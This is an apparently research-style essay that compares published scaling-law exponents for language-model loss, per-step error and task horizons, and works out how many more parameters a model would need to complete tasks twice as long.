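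Suppose a user wants one of 1,024 equally likely files, and the request rules out all but two. Choosing among 1,024 files takes ten bits, and the request supplies nine of them, so the ceiling is 90%. But a model can only guess between the two remaining files, so its chance of success is 50%.

Majumdar divides the missing share, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable part comes from context that exists but is absent from the input. If the user in the example knows which file is wanted, asking one yes-or-no question raises the ceiling to 100%. The subjective part comes from ambiguity that no further fact could settle, as when readers disagree about which ending of a story is better. A second theorem shows that extra context can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable part.

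Many different programs can satisfy a fully specified coding request, and nobody could predict which one a programmer will write, so predicting the exact text has a loss floor above zero. Majumdar treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, so the ceiling on reliability is still 100%. A positive loss floor therefore does not imply a limit on how reliably a model can complete a checkable task.

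A ceiling of 100% also doesn't mean that any model will reach it. For example, the input to a hard calculation determines the answer, but finding the answer may take an impractical amount of computation. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which error falls with model size either, so it cannot provide α.

It also has limited implications for long tasks, because missing information need not add a new risk at every step. If the user's request leaves a choice between two files, the model has a 50% chance of picking the right one, whether the work that follows takes 100 steps or 10,000. A model would have no 80% horizon for such tasks, but its 40% horizon could grow without limit as its other errors became rarer. If each part of a task brought a new ambiguity, the chance of success would shrink with length, and even the 40% horizon would have a limit.

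Majumdar derives a minimum failure rate for whole outputs, but the bound is weak for most text. It depends on the ratio of the information needed to specify an acceptable output to the most information a text of that length could contain. This ratio is at most 16% if ordinary text has the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats per token and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The minimum failure rate is the ratio minus R*, so it is above zero only when the input resolves less than 16% of the uncertainty. It also does not rise with length if the information per token stays the same. Majumdar notes that the result is trivial for tasks whose outputs are nearly determined.

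A further proposition gives exponential decline only by assuming that every step has at least a fixed chance ε of a fatal error and that later tokens cannot repair earlier mistakes. The chance of completing T steps is then at most e^(−εT), much as in LeCun's argument. Majumdar adds a penalty for smaller errors that accumulate, but the proof of that stronger bound supports only e^(−εT/2) times the penalty, which is half the stated rate. Neither version shows that a real task has a minimum ε. That depends on whether the task keeps requiring information the model lacks, and whether the model can get it along the way by opening a file, running a test or asking the user.

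## Published exponents for loss against model size

Fitted exponents for loss against model size range from 0.076 to 0.52. By the formula for model size, a task twice as long needs 9,100 times as many parameters with the lowest exponent and about four times as many with the highest. Much of this gap comes from whether the fit includes a loss floor. The exponent describes how fast the total loss falls as models grow if the fit has no floor, but only how fast the reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls if it has one.

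### From 0.076 to 0.34

The exponent of 0.076 comes from the 2020 OpenAI study that Forethought used for its 13th-power calculation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their training text, WebText2, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. For models with plenty of data and training time, they fitted

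L = (8.8 × 10^13/N)^0.076.

Each doubling of model size N reduces the loss by 5%. Two other fits in the study, which also varied the amount of data or the training time, gave exponents of 0.076 and 0.077. The exponent was nearly the same for loss measured on books, Wikipedia and other web text.

Under this formula, the loss approaches zero as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the real loss must level off above zero, because text is never fully predictable, but they saw no sign of this even in their largest models.

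For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. Their fit, the Chinchilla formula, includes a floor of 1.69 nats, which they interpret as the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. The exponent of 0.34 applies only to the parameter term, which shrinks by 21% with each doubling of N.

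Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later checked this fit. They reconstructed the losses of 245 models from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, left out five outliers, and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" traced the difference between its fitted constants and those of Hoffmann and colleagues to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The early stop also explains why they reported such narrow confidence intervals. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

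The correction changes the floor and the data exponent significantly but barely affects α. With Besiroglu and colleagues' value, a task twice as long needs 7.3 times as many parameters instead of 7.7. Moving α by their standard error of 0.02 in either direction gives a range of 6.6 to 8.3 times.

### How the floor changes the exponent

For Chinchilla itself, the parameter term is only 0.083 nats out of a total loss of 1.94. Doubling the parameters would remove 21% of that term but less than 1% of the total. On log-log axes, the slope of the total loss at any point is 0.34 times the parameter term's share of the total, or

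0.34 × 0.083/1.94 ≈ 0.015.

Someone who mistook 0.015 for α would conclude that doubling the task length requires about 10^20 times as many parameters.

A small mistake about the floor can also change the exponent considerably. Suppose the formula is exactly right and a researcher trains models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters on unlimited data, getting losses of 2.044 and 1.852 nats. The researcher subtracts an assumed floor from both losses and calculates the exponent from what remains.

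| Assumed floor (nats) | Resulting exponent | Growth in N for a task twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 10 million times |
| 1.00 | 0.09 | 2,600 times |
| 1.50 | 0.19 | 39 times |
| 1.69 (correct) | 0.34 | 7.7 times |
| 1.75 | 0.46 | 4.5 times |

An error of 0.06 nats, about 3% of the loss, is enough to move the exponent from 0.34 to 0.46.

A wrong floor is easier to detect when the models vary more in size, because it makes the points bend away from a straight line. With no floor, the exponent would be 0.08 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters and 0.04 between 1 billion and 10 billion. With a floor of 1.75, the two values would be 0.39 and 0.46, a slight bend that is easy to miss if the losses are noisy.

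### Why the first two studies disagreed

If the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.34, the total loss should have curved visibly over the wide range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested. They saw an almost straight line partly because they left embeddings, the parameters that convert each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts. They did this because models of different depths then fell on a single line.

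Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimate the total from the number of non-embedding parameters, n, as

N = n + 47,491·n^(1/3).

Embeddings roughly double the parameter count of a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters, but add only 5% to that of a model with a billion. Among very small models, a thousandfold increase in non-embedding parameters therefore raises the total only about tenfold, so the loss falls much less than one would expect from a thousandfold increase.

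Pearce and Song compared the two studies' exponents for loss against compute, although their main subject was how each study divided compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.057, while the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies 0.155 for the reducible loss. When Pearce and Song simulated small models with that formula, left out the embeddings and fitted the results without a floor, they got 0.066.

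The same method can account for most of the gap between 0.076 and 0.34. Applying the conversion for N to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with unlimited data, gives a total loss that falls from 6.5 nats at 1,000 non-embedding parameters to 2.0 at 1.5 billion. The average slope is 0.083, and the local slope stays between about 0.05 and 0.10 throughout. Counting only non-embedding parameters flattens the curve for small models, and the loss floor flattens it for large ones. A reducible loss with an exponent of 0.34 can thus look like a total loss with an exponent of about 0.08 across six orders of magnitude in model size. This calculation shows only that the two results are compatible, because it applies the formula to models far smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and the two studies used different text.

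Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the disagreement on learning-rate schedules. The learning rate sets how much each training update changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so using a single schedule understates how well a model can do with less data.

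Pearce and Song found that training schedules mattered less than how parameters were counted. They trained models of up to 4.6 million parameters and fitted the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74, while four training schemes gave values between 0.46 and 0.58. They report that Porian and colleagues, who reproduced the 2020 study in larger experiments, also found that leaving out the embeddings had the largest effect. The second-largest effect came from a warm-up period of gradually rising learning rate that was too long for small models, and the third from incomplete tuning. Training problems that mainly hurt small models exaggerate the benefit of larger ones.

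The fitted exponent also depends on the range of model sizes tested. Most of the models in the 2020 study were much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and many had under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in how the lowest achievable loss fell with compute, even among their larger models, so predictions from small models differed from those based on large ones.

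The ratio of training tokens to parameters also needs to vary across the models in a study. If it is constant, parameters and data grow together, and their effects are hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested formulas fitted at a single ratio on models with other ratios. The Chinchilla form explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and the form Kaplan and colleagues used explained 50%.

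The effect of data quality is less clear. Pearce and Song cite work by Bi and colleagues in which cleaner text favoured larger models trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found little difference between web text and code, with the best model size growing as compute to the power of 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on code. But these results concern how to divide compute between model size and data, which depends on the ratio of the size exponent to the data exponent. If better text raised both exponents by the same proportion, α would change but the best model size would still grow with compute at the same rate.

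### Fits from 2025 and 2026

Nearly all more recent fits include a floor, but their exponents still differ. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied how loss changes with a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has values, so the representations overlap and interfere with one another, which the paper calls superposition. When many representations share a space, their average squared overlap shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. If this interference causes most of the reducible loss, doubling the width should halve that loss.

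They tested this on four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After allowing for a floor, the loss fell as width to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count grows as width to the power of 2.52. If the same holds for the open models, their loss falls as parameter count to the power of about 0.36.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extended the theory to depth, the number of layers. They argue that each layer makes similar small corrections and that the layers' errors average out, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls in inverse proportion to depth. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, and the parts of the loss due to width and depth both fall as N^(−1/3). In this theory, the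 text and design details change the coefficients but leave the exponent at one third.

Liu and Gore show that an exponent of one third fits the Chinchilla losses and those of Farseer, a set of training runs that Li and colleagues released in 2025. But in these tests they fixed the exponent in advance and fitted only the coefficients, so the fit makes one third plausible without ruling out other values.

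Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, analysed the same Farseer runs and found smaller exponents. They objected that Hoffmann and colleagues had simply added a parameter term to a data term. In such an additive formula, extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount whether a model has seen little data or a great deal. In the Farseer runs, extra parameters helped more when there was more data. Videau and colleagues therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power, k:

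L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

Here E is the floor. Setting k to 1 gives the additive formula. With unlimited data, the reducible loss in this coupled formula falls as N^(−αk), so αk replaces α in the formula for model size.

They fitted both formulas to Farseer and to 134 of their own training runs on web text, code and mathematics. They held out the largest models and longest runs to test the predictions. The best-fitting values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45, which gave much smaller effective exponents than the additive formula. The table lists the main fits, with αk as the exponent for coupled formulas. The floors are not directly comparable because the studies used different texts and tokenizers.

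| Fit | Training runs and model sizes | Floor | Exponent | Size exponent | Growth in N for a task twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | WebText2; 768 to 1.5 billion, without embeddings | None | 0.076 | 13.2 | 9,100 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, additive | Chinchilla runs; 70 million to 16 billion | 1.69 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 7.7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, additive | 240 of the Chinchilla runs | 1.82 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 7.3 times |
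| Liu and colleagues, fitted to width | Four open families; 100 million to 70 billion | Varies | about 0.36 | 2.8 | 6.8 times |
| Liu and Gore, fixed by theory | Chinchilla and Farseer runs | Fitted | 0.33 | 3 | 8 times |
| Videau and colleagues, additive | Farseer; 100 million to 6.4 billion | 0.45 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Videau and colleagues, coupled | Farseer | 0.03 | 0.13 | 7.6 | 200 times |
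| Videau and colleagues, additive | Own runs; 134 million to 4.9 billion | 1.75 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, coupled | Own runs | 1.14 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 21 times |

Researchers have fitted exponents of 0.13, 0.27 and 0.33 to the same Farseer runs. Doubling the task length would require 200 times as many parameters if the exponent is 0.13, 13 times as many if it is 0.27, and eight times as many if it is 0.33. For a task ten times as long, the additive fit of Videau and colleagues (0.27) implies about 5,000 times as many parameters, and their coupled fit (0.13) implies about 40 million times as many.

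The two formulas differ so much because the same flattening of the loss is attributed to a high floor in the additive formula and to a slow fall in the reducible part in the coupled one. For a model with 1 billion parameters and unlimited data, the floor makes up about 70% of the loss in the additive fit to Farseer and about 4% in the coupled fit. Videau and colleagues do not believe the floor is really close to zero. They conclude that their runs determine the total loss but not how it divides into a floor and a slowly falling remainder, because no model was large enough for the loss to stop falling.

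Some evidence favours the coupled formula. On the largest of Videau and colleagues' own runs, which neither fit had used, its predictions were off by 0.7% on average, compared with 5.2% for the additive formula. The coupled exponent was also more stable. When they repeated the fits on only the runs that used less compute, the additive exponent rose from 0.27 to 0.39 on Farseer and from 0.34 to 0.52 on their own data. The coupled exponent rose by only about 0.01 in each case.

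The coupled formula does not have this advantage on every dataset. On the largest Farseer runs, its average error was 2.3%, similar to the additive formula's 2.5%. On the original Chinchilla losses, the best value of k was 0.77, much closer to the additive formula, and the two formulas predicted about equally well. An exponent near one third is therefore well supported for the Chinchilla models, but the exponent may be much lower on newer data.

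### The 4/d explanation

Sharma and Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, d, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where most of the data lie. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) restates the argument. Suppose a model approximates a smooth function by dividing a d-dimensional cube into N small cells, one for each parameter. Each cell has sides of length N^(−1/d). If the model uses a straight-line approximation within each cell, its error is proportional to the square of that length, and its squared error is proportional to the fourth power. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

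An exponent of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions, and one of 0.076 to about 53. Succi and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension for modern chatbots at around 100, which would give an exponent of 0.04. They add that a rough function, which changes abruptly from place to place, would lower the exponent further.

This result does not show that exponents must be small. Succi and colleagues introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, which does not rule out larger values, but then conclude that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. Also, the error that 4/d describes shrinks to zero as N grows, so it is the reducible loss, whereas the small exponents they want to explain come from fits to the total loss.

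The theory also conflicts with that of Liu and Gore, in which the exponent barely depends on the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer some support for the view that the exponent depends on the data. They measured how quickly the links between words weaken with distance, and how much each extra word of context helps to predict the next. They used these measurements to predict how fast loss falls with more training data, and the predictions matched small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia. Their theory covers only the data exponent, so it gives no value for α.

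### Are the exponents ruinously small?

Ord's essay for Forethought and a 2025 paper by Coveney and Succi treat small exponents as a sign that scaling is extremely inefficient. Coveney and Succi calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, which they consider unsustainable. Ord adds that in the Chinchilla results, the curve of loss against compute bends on log-log axes, so the resources needed for each further improvement grow even faster than a power law would predict.

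Both arguments count the whole loss as inaccuracy. But under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, no model of any size could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of it is 0.97 nats, well below the lowest loss the formula allows. Ord measures accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, and by that measure even an infinitely large model with unlimited data would be only 15% more accurate than Chinchilla. The curve bends because the loss is approaching a limit set by the text, and it would bend even if the model's own errors were falling quickly.

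Liu, Liu and Gore fit the loss floor separately. They attribute it to uncertainty in language, which larger models cannot remove, and find that the rest of the loss falls much faster as models grow. Succi, Coveney and Hansen take this as a claim that earlier exponents were small because the fits ignored the floor, and reply that including it does not make scaling sustainable.

In their reply, they define a "running" exponent, which is the slope of the total loss at each model size. If the floor is a fraction p of the loss at N = 1, and the rest falls as N^(−1/3), the floor becomes the larger part once N exceeds

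((1 − p)/p)³.

For p = 1%, this happens at just under a million parameters. They conclude that the Chinchilla exponent is irrelevant to today's large models, whose total loss falls much more slowly.

The calculation is right about the total loss. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the parameter term falls below the floor at about 10 million parameters, and every modern large language model is far larger. Whether this matters for reliability depends on what the floor consists of. If it reflects only the choice between equally good words, such as "big" and "large", it causes no failures, however much of the loss it makes up. In that case, if errors fall in proportion to the reducible loss, the exponent of the reducible loss is the one that matters for longer tasks.

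Succi and colleagues regard a non-zero remaining error as a defect. They argue that the error of any sound numerical method, including machine learning, should vanish as its resources grow. But the reducible loss is the quantity to compare with a numerical error, and it does vanish in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as parameters and data increase.

Even so, an exponent of 0.34 is low by the standards of numerical computing. Succi and colleagues note that many grid-based methods have an exponent of about 2, so halving the error takes only 1.4 times the resources. Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling, have an exponent of about one half and need four times the resources, which specialists regard as poor. At an exponent of 0.34, language models need 7.7 times as many parameters. The case Succi and colleagues make against scaling is therefore weaker than it would be with an exponent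 of 0.1, but even after allowing for the floor, reducing error takes a large increase in model size.

A fitted floor may also include more than harmless ambiguity. In the runs of Videau and colleagues, the additive formula puts the floor at 1.75 nats and the coupled formula puts it at 1.14. The difference of 0.61 nats is either unpredictability that no model can remove or loss that larger models would remove slowly. If the slowly falling loss includes mistakes that make tasks fail, an exponent of 0.23 is a better guide than 0.34, and doubling the task length takes 21 times as many parameters instead of eight. Loss data alone cannot show how many of these mistakes there are, which is a reason to measure error rates directly.

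## Error rates and task lengths measured directly across model sizes

Only a few studies have measured how a model's error rate, or the length of task it can complete, changes with its size. Their exponents run from 0.16 to 0.36, so doubling the task length would take between 7 and 76 times as many parameters. The highest exponent comes from the study that measured error per step most directly, but its models were far smaller than modern language models.

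### Error per step in pixel models

The error measured in *Pixel is All You Need* comes closest to ε as the formula defines it. The paper's models take in and produce only images. A question, such as an arithmetic expression, appears as printed text on a square canvas. The model then generates a series of frames, each of which is one step and adds a piece of working, until it writes an answer at the bottom.

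To measure the error per step, the researchers gave a model a correct canvas and had it generate the next frame. On text tasks, a frame counted as wrong if any character in it was wrong. Because every test started from a correct canvas, the result is the chance of an error when all earlier steps were right. In a real run, the model continues from its own frames, which may have small blemishes even when every character is right. The researchers added slight noise to the input during training to make the models tolerate these blemishes.

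They trained models of five sizes, from 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, and repeated each training run with five random seeds. Every run used the same recipe and lasted 132,000 training steps, so the larger models did not see more data. The text score averages the error on three tasks: arithmetic expressions with four operations, multiplication of four-digit numbers, and questions that combine facts from a small database of people. For the four smaller sizes, the median error followed

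ε = 49.6·N^(−0.360),

where N leaves out embeddings.

A second set of models learned three tasks that mix text and pictures. Models with 33 million parameters or more mastered two of them, so the researchers fitted a power law only to the third, in which the model traces one curve through a tangle of others. The error on that task followed 111·N^(−0.340).

Both fits left out the largest model but predicted its error well. On the text tasks, the measured error was 2% below the prediction. On curve tracing, the measured error was 13.6%, which is 8% above the predicted 12.6%. Some of this accuracy may be luck. Results varied so much between training seeds that the 90% interval for the difference between measured and predicted error is −26% to +23% on the text tasks and −4% to +24% on curve tracing.

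If the error stays constant during a task, the text errors give these horizons:

| Parameters | Error per step | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 17.4% | 3 steps |
| 130 million | 6.4% | 10 steps |
| 458 million | 3.7% | 18 steps |

The smallest model has a 47% chance of completing four steps, so its horizon is just short of four. A 60-fold increase in size therefore lengthens the horizon about fivefold. If the power law continued, a horizon of 100 steps would require a model with about 50 billion parameters.

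These horizons are calculated rather than measured, because the test problems were much shorter than 18 steps. For example, multiplying two four-digit numbers takes five frames, four for the partial products and one for the sum.

Neither fit includes a floor. On the text tasks, the error fell slightly faster between the two largest sizes than between the smaller ones, which is the opposite of what a floor would cause. But the 90% interval for the largest model's error runs from 2.7% to 4.4%, wide enough to be consistent with some flattening. On curve tracing, including the largest model in the fit lowers the exponent from 0.340 to 0.324.

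### Exponents that vary by task

The same paper gives success rates on whole problems for models with 33 million and 130 million parameters. These allow a rough estimate of the exponent for each task. If p is the chance of solving a problem of T steps, then −ln p is about T·ε. T is the same for both models, so it cancels, and

α ≈ ln(ln p₁/ln p₂)/ln(N₂/N₁),

where 1 stands for the smaller model and 2 for the larger.

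| Task | Success at 33 million | Success at 130 million | Implied exponent | Growth in N for a task twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 83.4% | 88.3% | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Tracing two curves and adding their values | 29.5% | 49.2% | 0.40 | 5.8 times |
| Word problems | 47.8% | 78.6% | 0.82 | 2.3 times |
| Arithmetic, counting and painting | 61.9% | 98.1% | 2.3 | 1.3 times |

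Two model sizes are too few to show that a power law holds, and these models trained for only 40,000 steps. But each success rate comes from 1,024 problems, so the differences are too large to be sampling error.

In the last task, the model works out an expression such as 7 − 2, counts the dots in three regions, and paints the region whose count matches. The task takes 17.7 frames on average, so the smaller model's 61.9% success rate corresponds to an error of about 2.7% per frame, and the larger model's 98.1% to about 0.11%. Quadrupling the parameters raised the 50% horizon from about 25 frames to about 640. An exponent of 0.36 would have raised it only to about 42.

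One possible explanation is that the smaller model had not fully learned one of the operations by the end of training. When a model learns an operation, its error can fall abruptly. Averaging over several tasks can smooth out such drops. The exponent of 0.36 comes from an average over three very different tasks, so it may not apply to any one of them.

### Success on whole tasks after reinforcement learning

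He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied models closer to those in practical use. They trained language models as agents, which solve problems by using tools such as a Python interpreter or a web browser. Their main subject was which kinds of training data help most, but they also fitted a law for model size. For this they used six models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and gave each enough training data that more would have helped little. They obtained

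L = 0.10 + 0.85·N^(−0.30),

where N appears to be in billions. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 0.26 to 0.34, so doubling the task length would take 7.7 to 14 times as many parameters if the floor of 0.10 had no effect.

He and colleagues' "loss-equivalent" measure, L, is −ln p, where p is the share of test tasks that the agent completes. It does not measure how well a model predicts text. An agent that completes half of its tasks has an L of 0.69, and one that completes 90% has an L of 0.11.

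For tasks of equal length and difficulty, L is about T·ε, so it has the same exponent as the error per step. For a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the two exponents can be very different. Suppose again that half of the tasks are easy, with 0.1 expected errors, and half are hard, with 5. A model then completes 46% of them. If ten times as many parameters cut every error rate by 54%, as they do at α = 0.34, success rises to 53%. L falls from 0.79 to 0.64, which implies an exponent of only 0.09, because the smaller model already completed most of the easy tasks and the larger one still fails most of the hard ones. The exponent of 0.30 that He and colleagues found could therefore understate how quickly the error per step falls.

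The floor matters more for long tasks. If L cannot fall below 0.10, no model can complete more than about 90% of the test tasks. The effect on longer tasks depends on why the remaining 10% fail.

Every step may carry a small risk of error that larger models cannot remove. Tasks in the mathematics and coding tests took 3.4 steps on average, so an error floor of 0.10 per task amounts to about 0.03 per step. The 50% horizon could then never exceed about 24 steps. Starting from 8 billion parameters, the first doubling of the horizon would require 23 times as many parameters, the second would require a further factor of about 160, and a third would be impossible. Without the floor, each doubling would require ten times as many parameters.

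Alternatively, about one task in ten might fail for a reason unrelated to its length, such as a wrong answer key or missing information. Such failures would rule out a 95% horizon but would not limit the 50% horizon. Distinguishing the two cases would require success rates at several task lengths for each model size, but the fit combines all lengths into one number.

The floor is also uncertain, and its margin of error of 0.03 means the limit on the horizon could be anywhere from 18 to 34 steps. The choice of floor also affects the exponent, as it does for text loss. He and colleagues tested this for one of their data exponents, which measures how fast L falls as agents train in more varied environments. The exponent was 0.36 with no floor, 0.41 with a floor of 0.10 and 0.44 with a floor of 0.15.

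The constants do not match all of the paper's own results. The formula gives a success rate of 62% for a model with 14 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained a model of that size on a similar amount of data to test their recipe for dividing a training budget, and it completed 51% of the mathematics and coding tasks. They warn that the size exponent is untested at 70 billion parameters and above. They claim only the order of their data exponents, with variety of environments first, variety of tasks second and repeated attempts last, and treat the values as estimates for the models they tested.

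They also describe 0.30 as much smaller than a Chinchilla exponent of about 0.5, but these exponents measure different things. The 0.5 is the exponent for how the optimal amount of training data grows with compute. The Chinchilla exponent for loss against parameters is 0.34, which is at the edge of their confidence interval.

### Horizons on permutation puzzles

Researchers can measure the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half without estimating its error rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) did this with puzzles in which a model must put a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's length is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which ranged from 1 to 60. The models reasoned in writing, without tools, and a solution counted only if its swaps produced exactly the right order. Each model attempted 5,000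 puzzles three times.

They looked for a law in four open models whose designs are public:

| Model | Parameters | Width | Measured 50% horizon | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 billion | 3,584 | 19 swaps | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | 20 swaps | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 8,192 | 28 swaps | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72 billion | 8,192 | 28 swaps | 28.4 |

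The last column comes from

T ≈ 0.314·√m,

where m is the model's width. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so m ∝ N^(1/3). Substituting this gives

T ∝ N^(1/6), and therefore N ∝ T^6.

A task twice as long would need 64 times as many parameters. Guo and colleagues report that a law based directly on parameter count, T ∝ N^0.16, fits at least as well. Under that law, the size exponent is 6.25, and each doubling of task length requires 76 times as many parameters. Extending the 70-billion-parameter model's horizon from 28 swaps to 56 would take about 5 trillion parameters.

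The evidence for either law is thin. Guo and colleagues chose the constant 0.314 by inspection to fit the same four models. These models come in effectively two sizes, around 7 billion and around 70 billion parameters, and almost any smooth curve can pass near two points. The fitted horizons are within 2% of the measured ones, but the measured ones varied by 1.2 to 1.5 swaps (5% to 7%) between runs. Moving the two Llama horizons by that much in opposite directions changes the exponent for parameter count from about 0.16 to 0.10 or 0.21. A task twice as long would then need a model roughly 1,000 times or 27 times as large, respectively. The larger models are also wider and deeper, with more attention heads, so we can't tell from these data which of these differences lengthened the horizon.

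Even if the horizon exponent were known precisely, it would equal the error exponent only if the error rate stayed constant during a task. Guo and colleagues estimate that the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o starts at about 2% per swap and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each swap. Halving its error rate at every point would therefore extend its horizon from 22 swaps to 36, rather than doubling it to 44. If the open models behave similarly, a horizon that grows as N^0.16 corresponds to an error rate that falls as about N^(−0.22).

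The design of the puzzles may contribute to this rise. A list of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps, so the longest puzzles use longer lists, and the model has more to keep track of at each step. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these puzzles alone cannot separate the effect of more steps from the effect of longer lists. They found horizons in a similar range on other exercises that added steps without giving the model more to track at each one.

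The 50% horizon also doesn't fully describe performance. GPT-4o has a shorter horizon than Llama-3.3-70B (22 swaps against 28), but it solved more of the puzzles that needed over 20 swaps (28% against 25%). Its accuracy must decline more gradually, so its horizon would be longer than Llama-3.3-70B's at some success rate below 50%.

Among models from different developers, or with different training, size is a poor predictor of how long a task a model can complete. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 31 swaps and the larger o3 only 29, although both are "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* likewise found only a weak correlation with model size.

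### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues compared models from the same family on their running-sum task, which can be lengthened without making each step harder. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models added numbers from −99 to 99 and had to give each new total without first writing out any reasoning. Each model attempted 100 sequences.

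All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. However, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. In both families, the horizon increased markedly with model size.

If the error rate were constant, a horizon of 15 turns would imply an error of about 4.5% per turn, which is hard to reconcile with almost perfect accuracy at the start. Accuracy fell from turn to turn, partly because mistakes in a model's earlier answers made new ones more likely. A single-step test would therefore have greatly overestimated the horizon.

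Larger models do better here even though the task doesn't require their greater factual knowledge or planning ability, since the prompt supplies the values and the order in which to add them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits that do the same calculation and cancel out one another's errors. The researchers tried to imitate this by sampling many answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn and taking the most common one. This helped only slightly, and less than using a larger model. Redundancy inside a model may still be the explanation, since a vote over finished answers cannot correct an error that most of the samples share.

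They reported that the gains from size did not seem to diminish. A rough calculation supports their decision not to fit a law to so few sizes. From 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the horizon should double if it grows as N^0.34, and increase by 40% if it grows as N^0.16. With 100 sequences per model, sampling error alone makes each horizon uncertain by about 14%. An exponent calculated from the smallest and largest Qwen3 models would therefore have a standard error of about 0.1. If that exponent were 0.34, doubling the task length would take 5 to 18 times as many parameters, within one standard error either way. Using all four sizes would narrow this range somewhat but would not show whether the relation is a power law.

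Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such a simple exercise is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. Real tasks have many possible actions and often more than one correct plan. Many also allow a model to correct its mistakes, but the researchers' measure of success gives no credit for doing so.

### Comparing the exponents

| Study | Quantity measured | Model sizes | Exponent | Size exponent | Growth in N for a task twice as long |
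|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pixel is All You Need*, text tasks | Error per frame | 7.6 million to 458 million | 0.36 | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| *Pixel is All You Need*, curve tracing | Error per frame | 7.6 million to 458 million | 0.34 | 2.9 | 7.7 times |
| He and colleagues | −ln of whole-task success, above a floor | 0.6 billion to 32 billion | 0.30 | 3.3 | 10 times, ignoring the floor |
| Guo and colleagues, from width | 50% horizon | 7 billion to 72 billion | about 0.17 | 6 | 64 times |
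| Guo and colleagues, from parameters | 50% horizon | 7 billion to 72 billion | 0.16 | 6.25 | 76 times |
| Sinha and colleagues | 50% horizon | 4 billion to 32 billion | Not fitted | – | – |

The studies differ in too many ways to show that the benefit of size fades as models grow, even though the exponents are lower for larger models. A horizon exponent includes any rise in error during the task, unlike an exponent measured on single frames that each start from a correct canvas. An exponent for whole-task success also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Using a horizon or whole-task exponent as α in the formula can give the wrong model size even if the fit is perfect.

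The training also differed. All the pixel models were trained on the same amount of data, so only their size varied, whereas the developers of the Qwen and Llama models chose the data and methods for each one. The fitted exponent overstates the effect of size if a developer gave its larger models more or better training, and understates it if the developer put extra effort into its small models.

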